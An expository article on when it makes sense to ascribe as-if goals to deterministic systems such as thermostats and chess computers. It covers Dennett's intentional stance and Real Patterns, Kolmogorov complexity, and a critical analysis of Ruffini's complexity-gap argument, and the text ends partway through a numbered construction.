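# Ascribing as-if objectives to deterministic systems: the intentional stance and its limits

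## What it means to ascribe an objective to a deterministic system

A thermostat set to 21 degrees Celsius turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The thermostat has no choice, yet people naturally say it is trying to keep the room at 21 degrees. They are ascribing an objective to a deterministic system, one whose current state and inputs determine its next state and output. The objective is an *as-if objective* when the speaker claims only that the system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and leaves open whether anything inside the system represents that goal.

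Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over when it is justified to ascribe objectives to machines. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about the machine's state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the practice its usual name, the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires instead of working from its physical make-up. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a long dispute in which some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others reply that these devices merely behave like agents in some ways. They set aside the question of true agency and ask in what sense even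 a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

### Two descriptions of a thermostat

Suppose the thermostat closes the heater's switch when its sensor reads below 20.5 degrees, opens it above 21.5, and leaves it as it is in between. An observer who knows this rule can predict every click from the sensor's readings. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the observer can still use the rule to predict that the heater will stay off while the room goes cold. To predict the room's temperature at eight this evening, the observer also needs to know the power of the heater, the insulation of the walls and the weather.

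The goal description, "it keeps the room at about 21 degrees", lets us predict the evening temperature immediately, in October and in January, and the prediction is the same for a thermostat of another make with slightly different switching points. It does not let us predict when the thermostat will click. The description is also only roughly true, because a simple on/off thermostat typically makes the temperature cycle within a band rather than settle exactly at the set value, as Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator*.

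The goal description also fails in the candle case, unless the observer adds a belief and says that the thermostat "takes" the room to be warm. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an explanation of this kind for a thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit. On his account, it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. A goal predicts an action only when combined with beliefs about the current situation and what the action will do.

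*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case between a device and an agent, because either description of it takes about a line. The paper's other examples favor one description. A falling stone is better described as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola rather than another path, and Newton's laws give the path directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves, is better described as an agent, because a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

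### Policies, rewards and optimal behaviour

A *policy* is the full rule from what a system receives to what it does, including inputs it has never met. The rule may depend on the whole history so far. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a simpler form, in which a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A *reward function* scores states or actions; theirs gives a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of a state and an action. A *utility function* scores a whole history or outcome. Whether the pipes survived the winter without freezing is a natural matter for a utility function, since no single minute settles it. (Usage varies: Orseau and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms.)

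If we simplify the thermostat to a single threshold, it has two states and two actions. We can then give a reward of 1 to any action that moves the room towards 21 degrees.

| State of the room | Reward for heating | Reward for idling | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 21 degrees | 1 | 0 | heats |
| Above 21 degrees | 0 | 1 | idles |

A policy picks one action in each row, so there are four policies. We compare them by adding up the rewards each one collects over time, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The total is the policy's *value*, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

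Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that heating always brings the room above 21 degrees by the next step and idling always lets it fall below. From a cold start, the thermostat earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A heater stuck on earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards. A heater stuck off earns nothing, and neither does a thermostat with the rule reversed. The thermostat's policy is the only optimal policy for this reward function.

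However, anyone could have filled in the table with the same numbers without considering comfort, by writing 1 beside whatever the thermostat does and 0 beside whatever it does not do. Much of the later argument depends on whether that matters.

One run also shows only a small part of a policy. During a hot week in July the thermostat never heats, and the record would look the same if its owner had set it to 15 degrees or unplugged it. A thermostat that distinguishes 100 readings, has two possible actions and has no memory could have any of 2^100 policies, and a run that includes only ten of the readings leaves 2^90 of them possible.

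Researchers ascribe objectives either from a system's full policy or from what it did in a particular run, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect knowledge of the policy. Orseau and colleagues work from a recorded trajectory, and Ruffini ties the as-if objective to a single realised episode, which he compares with what happens when the controller is off.

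### Three claims that sound alike

"The thermostat wants the room at 21 degrees" can express a claim about consistency, about explanation or about representation.

The consistency claim is that the system behaves as an optimal pursuer of the goal would. McGregor and colleagues put their central question in this form, and the table above shows the answer for the stripped-down thermostat. The claim is weak, because even a stone's fall is consistent with a desire to trace exactly that parabola.

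To be a good explanation, a goal must give a shorter account than the mechanical one, predict more, or connect facts that the mechanical account leaves separate. Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. He finds it incredible that physiology would reveal anything common to these movements but absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. The goal of getting food does connect them. By this standard, the stone's desire is not a good explanation, and the thermostat's is a borderline case.

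The representation claim is that some part of the system stands for the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A digital thermostat stores the number 21 and compares each reading with it. An old mechanical one has a screw that sets how far a metal strip must bend before it touches a contact. Whether the screw represents 21 degrees is debatable, and watching the heater will not settle it, because both devices can have the same policy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a related contrast. It interprets Dennett as holding that we can only describe how well a system is modelled as an agent, and combines that idea with a method that examines the internals of a policy.

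A system can represent an objective without behaving consistently with it, so representation is not a stronger form of consistency. If a digital thermostat's relay is wired backwards, it will heat a warm room and leave a cold one unheated, even though the target temperature of 21 is still stored in its memory.

### Two senses of "planner"

A planner turns an objective into behaviour, but writers use the term in two different senses. Armstrong and Mindermann use it for a mathematical map from reward functions to policies. The map includes all the rationality, irrationality and bias of the person or machine. Their simplest example is the greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Mathematically, this planner maps the reward table to the thermostat's policy, whether or not the thermostat computes anything of the kind.

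In ordinary speech, a planner is a process inside the system that takes a goal, predicts where different actions would lead and selects among them. AlphaGo's tree search is such a process, since it explores lines of play before AlphaGo moves. AlphaGo's policy network can play at a high level without the search, and Orseau and colleagues give it as an example of an entirely reactive system that still invites the intentional stance.

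Ruffini ascribes a "policy/planner" to a *regulator*, the part of a coupled system that acts on the rest to keep some measured quantity under control, as a thermostat does. The term refers to the map from the regulator's past inputs and outputs to its next action. He says it is tautological that any deterministic regulator has such a map, and he disclaims any suggestion of a planning module inside. Readers who take "planner" in the everyday sense will think he is claiming much more.

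### Kolmogorov complexity

Under several of the positions, the test of a goal, or of the behaviour itself, is how briefly it can be described. The standard measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

Suppose the heater logs one bit per minute, 1 for on and 0 for off, and runs without a break for 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The log is then 10,000 ones. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the same sequence as their example of a simple string: a program that prints 1 repeatedly needs about 13 bits for the number of repetitions and a small fixed amount for the loop.

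If somebody had set the heater by tossing a coin every minute, almost certainly no program much shorter than the log could generate it, because there are far fewer short programs than possible logs. Fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a million saves more than 20 bits. A string can look patternless and still have a short program, as the digits of π do.

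No program can compute K for every string. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) adapts Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that no short phrase can describe" is itself a short phrase that seems to describe that number. Suppose a program did compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program consists of the first, some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. If the fixed parts take 10,000 bits, then about 10,040 bits are enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. If the fixed parts are longer, replacing one million with a large enough number restores the contradiction, because the space needed to write a number grows only with its logarithm.

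Any file compressor, such as gzip, gives an upper bound, which researchers use when they need a figure in practice. They cannot in general tell how far the true value lies below it.

K also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi show why with LISP and Java. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for a string gives a LISP program for the same string. This program is longer by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every string. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. The constant matters little for very long strings, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of languages, which bears on whether an ascribed goal depends on the observer.

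The last piece connects length with probability. Feed a universal computer, one that can run any program, with bits from a fair coin. Each program must mark its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another; Bédard shows that without this condition the sum below can become infinite. The chance of tossing a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), and every extra bit halves it. Let m(x) be the total chance that the computer prints x, summed over all the programs that do so. The *coding theorem* states that, for some constant c that is the same for all strings,

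2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)).

The left half is immediate, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). The right half is less obvious. It means that a string's longer programs, however many there are, together raise the total by at most a constant factor.

If m is used as a prior, a weight assigned before any evidence comes in, a string that is 10 bits simpler gets about a thousand times more weight, up to that same factor. Orseau and colleagues weight descriptions of devices in the same way, so a description of length ℓ starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). The theorem is about a computer fed with coin tosses. One can accept the mathematics without the further assumption that short programs are also more probable for thermostats, or for the world at large.

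### What the positions disagree about

People who agree on the thermostat's switching rule still disagree about what a goal adds to it. Does every deterministic system, even a stone, behave optimally for some goal, and if so, what does it mean to single out the thermostat? Can a measure such as K pick out one objective without anybody choosing it? If an observer knows the whole policy, is there a fact about which goal and planner produced it? Two observers with different background knowledge or programming languages might ascribe different goals to the same thermostat, and it is unclear whether both could be right. If someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, does the goal it had in the living room help predict what it will do?

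## Dennett's view: goals as patterns that aid prediction

Dennett judges an ascribed goal by whether it helps someone predict what the system will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition applies whatever the system is made of and whether or not it is deterministic. It also leaves open whether the system really has beliefs. Someone who dislikes the word "beliefs" can say "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions.

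Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He thought it hopeless to look for a further test to separate things that really have beliefs and desires from things we merely find it useful to treat as if they did. On this view, an as-if objective differs from a real one only in degree. *Précis of The Intentional Stance*, his summary of the 1987 book that reprinted the essay, also counts a system as a believer if the strategy predicts and explains its performance, "whatever its innards".

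### The three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer rely on its design and have to use physics instead.

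When we take the *intentional stance*, we also assume that the system is well designed, so it will do what is rational given its goals and information. Dennett's main example is a chess computer, which a person could in principle predict from any of the three stances.

| Stance | How to predict the computer's next move | What can spoil the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Trace the currents through the circuits | A mistake about the physics or the starting state |
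| Design | Follow the program's instructions by hand | A hardware fault |
| Intentional | Work out the best move in the position | A hardware fault, or a program that plays badly |

Predicting from the stance in each row takes less work than from the one above it, but adds an assumption that may turn out false. Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance. The choice between stances is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

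### The intentional strategy on a chess computer

To apply the strategy, we first treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

Suppose a chess computer could take your knight with its rook, but you would then win the rook two moves later. You credit the computer with knowing the rules, the position of every piece and, if it looks a few moves ahead, the trap. You also credit it with wanting checkmate above all and wanting to keep its pieces in the meantime. A rook is usually valued at five pawns and a knight at three, so you predict that the computer will leave the knight alone. You would predict the same of a machine with different chips and a different program, if it played well.

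The strategy often can't single out one move. A player in the middle of a chess game typically has thirty or forty legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. The strategy can usually narrow the prediction to those few, which is much better than guessing.

Suppose the computer takes the knight after all. It may search only one move ahead and so lack information about the trap, its programmers may have given knights an unusually high value, or the program may have a bug. The move alone is consistent with all three explanations. Dennett observes that people normally first adjust their assumptions about the computer's information or the weights on its goals, and give up the assumption of rationality last. If they have to make too many adjustments, they end up predicting from the design stance.

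Dennett saw this circularity in 1971. To infer from a man's standing under a tree that he believes it is raining, we must assume that he wants to stay dry. To infer that he wants to stay dry, we must assume that he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids the circle with the word "ought" in the second and third steps. We start with the beliefs that suit the system's surroundings and the desires that suit its needs or purpose, and depart from them only when we have a reason. Natural selection supports the assumption that animals are well designed for survival, and the programmers' skill supports the assumption that a chess computer is well designed for chess.

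Dennett says that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five. The prediction assumes that they can get the answer right and want to, but its success shows nothing about how they do arithmetic. Similarly, predicting a chess computer's moves from the goal of winning does not show that it contains a planner in the everyday sense.

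### The lectern objection

An obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett raised it himself in the lecture that became *True Believers*, using the lectern in the room as his example. We could say that the lectern is perfectly rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. If a successful prediction of this kind is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

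Dennett replies that the strategy does not help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the strategy often gives us predictions that we could not get by any other practical method.

This makes the answer depend on what other methods the predictor has. An engineer can understand a simple thermostat without mentioning goals, while someone with no mechanical aptitude may find the goal useful. Dennett did not want to conclude that the thermostat is a believer for one of them and not for the other. He says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success would be an objective fact either way. In his view, even imaginary Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would miss a real pattern if they never adopted it. But the stance succeeds with the lectern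 too, and only the comparison with a simpler method excludes it. Dennett therefore still needs a way to make that comparison that doesn't depend on what a particular observer knows.

A strong temptation to ascribe a goal does not show that the ascription aids prediction. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses tiny nickel spheres that float on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assemble into snakes that swim about and can pick up other spheres, growing and speeding up as they do. Physicists understand the mechanism completely, yet beim Graben finds it almost inevitable to see the snakes as hungry predators. He takes this as evidence that a person who knows the physics can still use the intentional strategy. He is right, but the snakes swim erratically, and ascribing hunger to one does not help us predict which way it will turn next. We may ascribe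 hunger to the snakes more because of how they look than because it helps us predict what they do.

Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system, though about the simplest one worth considering. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of boilers. The same control mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so what its "goal" is about depends on the wiring. Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to put to any other use, and fewer interpretations of its internal states fit. He sees no definite point at which it begins to represent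 the world. In his account, we first predict its behaviour successfully and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a more general test based on pictures made of dots. He printed six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars that he calls *bar code*. He then added noise, from 1 per cent in frame D to 50 per cent in frame F. The bars are obvious in D and still visible in the frames with 25 per cent noise, but nobody can see them in F.

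We could send a frame to someone else by listing every dot in order. This list, the *bit map*, takes 900 bits for any frame. For frame D, it is much shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett generalises this into the criterion that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description much shorter than the series itself can specify it. The same idea is behind Kolmogorov complexity.

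A description counts as compression only if it belongs to a general system. Otherwise we could send one letter, such as "F", in place of any of the six frames and claim to have compressed it. Dennett points out that a system that named every possible 900-dot frame would need names up to 900 bits long, so it would save nothing.

Dennett gives no figures for how much bar code saves, but we can estimate them. Identifying one exception by its number among the 900 dots takes about 10 bits. There are more efficient ways to encode the exceptions than listing their numbers. If noise flips each dot with probability p, the best possible code needs an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot.

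| Frame | Dots flipped | Bits to list each exception | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

The total must also include the bits needed to describe the bars. A plain list of exceptions is shorter than the bit map only for frame D. With the best code, the list is shorter for every frame except F, but for frame E the difference is just 77 bits, and whether the bars can be described in fewer depends on the language. On a much longer strip with the same noise, the difference would grow with every row while the description of the bars stayed the same length, so the choice of language would no longer matter.

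The criterion also admits patterns that no one could detect by looking at the data. Dennett's noise came from a computer's pseudo-random generator, which is itself a short program. A long enough strip of frame F would therefore have a short description, namely the program that printed it, and so would contain a real pattern on a literal reading of the criterion. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark elsewhere in the paper that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. Only patterns that someone can find are useful for prediction.

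The same arithmetic applies to goals. Take a record of 1,000 moves by a chess computer, and suppose that each position allowed 35 legal moves, of which six were sensible. Specifying one of 35 moves takes about 5.1 bits, and specifying one of six takes about 2.6. If the computer always played a sensible move, then "it is trying to win" would shorten the record from about 5,100 bits to 2,600. The description would also have to include the rules and a method for finding sensible moves, but only once. Ascribing a desire to the lectern saves nothing, because "it stays where it is" is already shorter than any account of what the lectern believes and wants. Compression therefore gives us a reason to reject that ascription without relying on what we knew beforehand.

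A pattern in a system's behaviour can be real without a copy of it inside the system. To illustrate this, Dennett made another set of frames by a different process. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five positions across the frame, which gave blurred bands. A simple program then repeatedly picked a random vertical slit, three dots high, and gave all its dots the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp bars, although no step specified bars with sharp edges. The edges are more often a dot or so out of place than in the first set, so a close look would distinguish the two. Dennett argues that it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code. He thinks beliefs and desires may also be real without matching structures in the brain, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied.

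### A chess player in the Game of Life

The dots do nothing, so Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to connect patterns with goals. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. From one tick to the next, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, and every other cell will be off.

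The rule fixes the future of any starting arrangement. For example, three live cells in a horizontal row become a vertical column at the next tick. The middle cell has two live neighbours and stays live, while the two end cells have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and become live. One tick later, the column becomes a row again.

Five cells in the right arrangement form a *glider*, which reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four ticks. No cell moves, but people who watch the game soon talk about gliders that travel and "eaters" that destroy them. These descriptions let them predict quickly what will happen, as long as no debris gets in the way.

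Researchers have proved that gliders and similar parts could form a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation. Dennett cites an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre per cell would fill a screen three kilometres across. Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself. To predict the next move, an observer who saw only cells would have to calculate around 10¹⁸ updates, applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who knew which glider streams stood for which moves could instead predict it by looking at the chess position and working out White's best move.

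The example shows that ascribing a goal to a deterministic system can still be useful. An observer who knows the rule can predict everything without error, but predicting the next move from the goal takes far less work. It is also riskier, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine.

Dennett describes the saving as compression, but it differs from the saving in the dot frames. The rule of Life can be stated in three sentences, and together with the starting arrangement it already completely describes everything that will happen on the grid. The goal of checkmate cannot make that description much shorter. Instead, it lets an observer predict the chess moves, though not the cells, with less calculation and without knowing the state of trillions of cells. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program takes to run, so it does not measure the saving in calculation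 that makes the intentional stance attractive here.

### Error against brevity

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern, which includes some regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise, and is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is much easier to use and makes him just as much money.

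Jones may well be right about the money. If both men bet a dollar at a time at even odds and Jones is wrong a third of the time, he gains about 33 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90. If Brown needs three times as long to work out each prediction, they earn roughly the same per hour, and if he needs four times as long, Jones earns more. The best pattern therefore depends on how much money errors lose and how long predictions take to work out. Both men's winnings are real, however. Dennett contrasts them with astrologers, who have got rich only by selling their patterns, never by betting on them.

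Dennett then applies this to people. Brown and Jones now have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella, which agree on most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster, and Jones about whether she will take her own life. Each treats his own failures as noise. Both interpretations may be compact and reliable over the long run, with no pattern in the failures that would help either man improve his account. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes either interpretation the true description of what Ella believes, and an observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

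Dennett contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The two scales express the same facts in different numbers, whereas Brown and Jones make different bets. Some interpretations are still wrong, and this shows when their defenders have to attribute increasingly far-fetched beliefs to explain each failed prediction, for example that someone took bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

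In 1981 Dennett argued that the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a person could be ignored in practice, because people are so complex and so closely tied to their surroundings. This argument does not apply to a thermostat, because the simpler a system is, the more goals fit its behaviour equally well.

### What Dennett leaves informal

Dennett never says how to measure the success of the intentional stance. Accuracy, the number of predictions, the length of the description and the effort of calculation all count for or against an ascription, but he gives no common scale for them. The betting example can use money as a scale only because it sets odds and a time limit.

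Dennett also sets no minimum that a system must meet for the strategy to apply. It works on clams, which will not relax their grip until they are "convinced" the danger has passed, and on apple trees, which are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician applied it to lightning when explaining to Dennett how to protect a pump by giving the lightning a more "obvious" path to the ground. Dennett allows that some of these are metaphors or worse, but insists the strategy does work on them, at least a little.

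Dennett refused on principle to put a figure on how much irrationality an intentional system may show. He gave the example of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that nobody notices. They are still not playing a variant of chess that permits three illegal moves, and he thought it would be the same mistake to write a permitted level of error into the concept of belief. McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), defended this sort of vagueness more generally. He thought that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition for every possible state of the world destroys them without good reason. The argument is fair for everyday use, where people rarely need to rank systems such as clams and thermostats, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know which of two machines is more goal-directed.

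The third omission is a rule for choosing among rival ascriptions. In 1981 Dennett appealed to the "best (most predictive)" interpretation, but by 1991 he accepted that a less accurate one could be just as good if it was simpler. Bennett proposes a "unity condition", which requires a goal to unite behaviour that has no common mechanism behind it. His example of a food-seeking animal meets this condition, but a thermostat with one sensor and one switch seems not to.

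Part of the difficulty is that Dennett does not account for the complexity of the scheme an observer needs to translate glider streams in the Game of Life into chess moves. With a complicated enough scheme, one could read a game of chess into almost any large and busy grid. Millhouse (2021) suggests judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as containing it. By this standard, a genuine chess player is a system whose moves a short program can read off.

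## The view that compression yields an objective and implies a planner

Dennett left open how to choose among rival goals that fit the same behaviour. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Giulio Ruffini proposes an objective that the observer does not have to choose. He argues that if switching a device on makes some measured output much shorter to describe, the device very probably contains a model of its surroundings. He also argues that the device behaves as if it were minimising the length of that description, and that we can read it as having a planner.

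The argument is part of a wider theory in which an *algorithmic agent* uses a compressed model of the world, an objective function and a planner to keep itself or its kind going. Ruffini wants a test to determine from the outside whether a cell, an organism or a servo motor is such an agent.

### Compressibility as a sign of goals

Dennett used compression to decide whether a pattern is real, and Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, used it to measure how goal-directed behaviour appears. They imagined a passive observer who sees one sequence of sensor values and knows nothing about its source. Any direction in the behaviour should show up as a pattern, and any pattern makes the sequence compressible. They therefore defined apparent goal-directedness as the number of bits that a file compressor such as gzip saves on the sequence.

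By this measure a thrown ball is highly goal-directed, because the equations of motion compress its flight. Biehl and Polani therefore also looked for *apparent actions*, in which the same observation and memory lead to different results at different times. The ball shows none if the observer remembers its previous position, because two successive positions determine the rest of the flight. A speck of dust jostled by water molecules shows apparent actions but hardly any compressibility. A thief guessing the combination of a safe shows both, because he never tries the same combination twice.

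The thief's pattern of never repeating a combination shortens the description of his attempts. If the safe has 1,000 combinations and he tries each once in an arbitrary order, the list takes about 8,529 bits, compared with 9,966 for a list of the same length that allows repeats. But gzip would miss this pattern because it compresses by finding repeated stretches. The weather also passes both tests, since the same reading can precede rain or sunshine and the seasons make a long record compressible. To tell a thermostat from the weather, we need to know what the thermostat changes.

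### The complexity gap

Ruffini compares a run with the regulator on and a run with it off. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. W includes everything outside the regulator, which for a thermostat means the room, the heater and the weather. The *readout* x is a string of N bits taken from the world's output. For the comparison, a *null regulator* sends 0 at every step, and the same world then produces a readout y. The *complexity gap* is

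Δ = K(y) − K(x).

If Δ is above zero, R is a "good algorithmic regulator" for that world and that number of steps. The run with the regulator off is meant to exclude worlds whose readout would have been simple anyway.

Suppose we take 1,000 temperature readings of a room in spring, and log 0 if the room is within a degree of 21°C and 1 if it is not. With the thermostat off, sun, wind and open windows move the room in and out of this range so irregularly that no description of the log is much shorter than 1,000 bits. With the thermostat on, the log is all zeros except for ten faults at irregular times. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place ten faults among 1,000 readings, so specifying their positions takes about 78 bits, and specifying that there are ten takes a few more. The total is about 85 bits, not counting the fixed part of the program, which is about 915 fewer than with the thermostat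 off.

Since nobody can compute K in general, Ruffini recommends compressing both logs with the same compressor and taking the difference between the compressed lengths. Each length is an upper bound on K, but the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on Δ. If a short pseudo-random program drove the disturbances, gzip would still need about 1,000 bits for the off log, although its true complexity might be lower than that of the on log. Ruffini suggests repeating the runs and trying a randomised regulator as a control, which are sensible checks but would not reveal the short program.

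### From a simple readout to a shared model

Ruffini defines a model as shared information. The *mutual algorithmic information* of W and R,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

is the number of bits we save by describing the two programs together instead of separately. If it is positive, knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, and he says that the regulator contains a model of the world. The regulator does not need to contain a working copy of anything.

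His main theorem concerns how probable a particular pair of world and regulator is, given the readout. The derivation begins with the prior from the coding theorem, which gives a program p of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|). Once we have seen x, we discard every program that does not print x and divide the remaining weights by their total, m(x):

P(p | x) = 2^(−|p|) / m(x).

By the coding theorem, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so P(p | x) is roughly 2^(K(x) − |p|).

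A world and a regulator together make up such a program. A fixed piece of code unpacks the two, runs them against each other and prints the readout, so the whole program is K(W,R) bits long plus a constant. This gives

P((W,R) | x) ≈ 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)) = 2^(K(x) − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R)).

The off run then sets a minimum for K(W). Since W and a little fixed code are enough to print y, K(W) cannot be smaller than K(y) by more than a constant. In the example, the world program must be about 1,000 bits long. A deterministic world has no outside source of noise, so the irregular weather has to be written into it. When we replace K(W) by K(y), the difference K(x) − K(y) becomes −Δ, and for some constant C,

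P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ) · 2^(−K(R)).

The last factor is never more than 1, so Ruffini drops it, to keep attention on M and Δ:

**P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ).**

On his reading, a pair pays a factor of two for every bit by which its shared information falls short of the gap. He then moves from single pairs to the probability of all pairs with little shared information, and claims that for some constant C′ and every whole number k ≥ 0,

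Pr{M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k} ≤ C′ · 2^(−k).

If this tail claim held, the spring log would make it almost certain that the thermostat and its world share something like 900 bits.

### A thermostat that is too short

Suppose the thermostat's control program is 200 bits long. It cannot share more bits with the world than it has, so M is at most about 200. With a gap of 915, the tail claim gives such a regulator a probability of at most C′ · 2^(−715), which would practically rule out an ordinary thermostat as the explanation of a well-heated room.

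The thermostat's program can be so short because the thermostat has a sensor. It can respond to each change in the room as it happens, so its program does not need to contain a description of the weather. M compares the two programs as they are before the run and does not count the information they exchange during it.

Suppose instead that a heater has no sensor and follows a fixed schedule, each bit of which either flips the corresponding bit of the off log or leaves it alone. We could then reconstruct all 1,000 bits of the off log from the schedule and the 85-bit description of the on log. The schedule must therefore contain about 915 bits of information about the weather, so here the gap does measure the information the regulator shares with the world. Ruffini remarks that his algebra is the same whether or not a regulator uses feedback. That is true of the bound on a pair, but whether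 a large gap requires much shared information does depend on feedback.

The bound on a pair is correct, but it seems to favour shared information only because it omits the factor 2^(−K(R)). M cannot exceed K(R) by more than a small margin, so 2^M · 2^(−K(R)) is never much larger than 1, and every pair has a probability of at most roughly 2^(−Δ), however much its members share. Each shared bit doubles the bound, but it also takes up a bit of the regulator's program, which halves the bound again. For a given world, the posterior favours regulators with a small K(R) − M, the number of bits needed to describe the regulator given the world. It favours a 20-bit regulator that shares nothing with its world as much as a 935-bit regulator that shares 915 bits.

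The tail claim needs a further step, because a bound on each pair limits a group of pairs only if the group is not too large. If more than 2^k pairs each have a probability of up to 2^(−k), nothing prevents the total from being close to 1. A simple construction shows that the number of pairs does matter:

1. Take a very short regulator that always sends 1. It can share only a few bits with any world.
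2. For each possible off log z, take a world that prints the observed log x if the regulator's first signal is 1, and prints z otherwise.
3. Describing such a pair takes about K(x) + K(z) bits, or 85 + 1,000 in the example, so its probability given x is about 2^(−1,000), up to a constant factor.
4. There are 2^1,000 possible logs z, and nearly all of them are about as complex as a string of that length can be.

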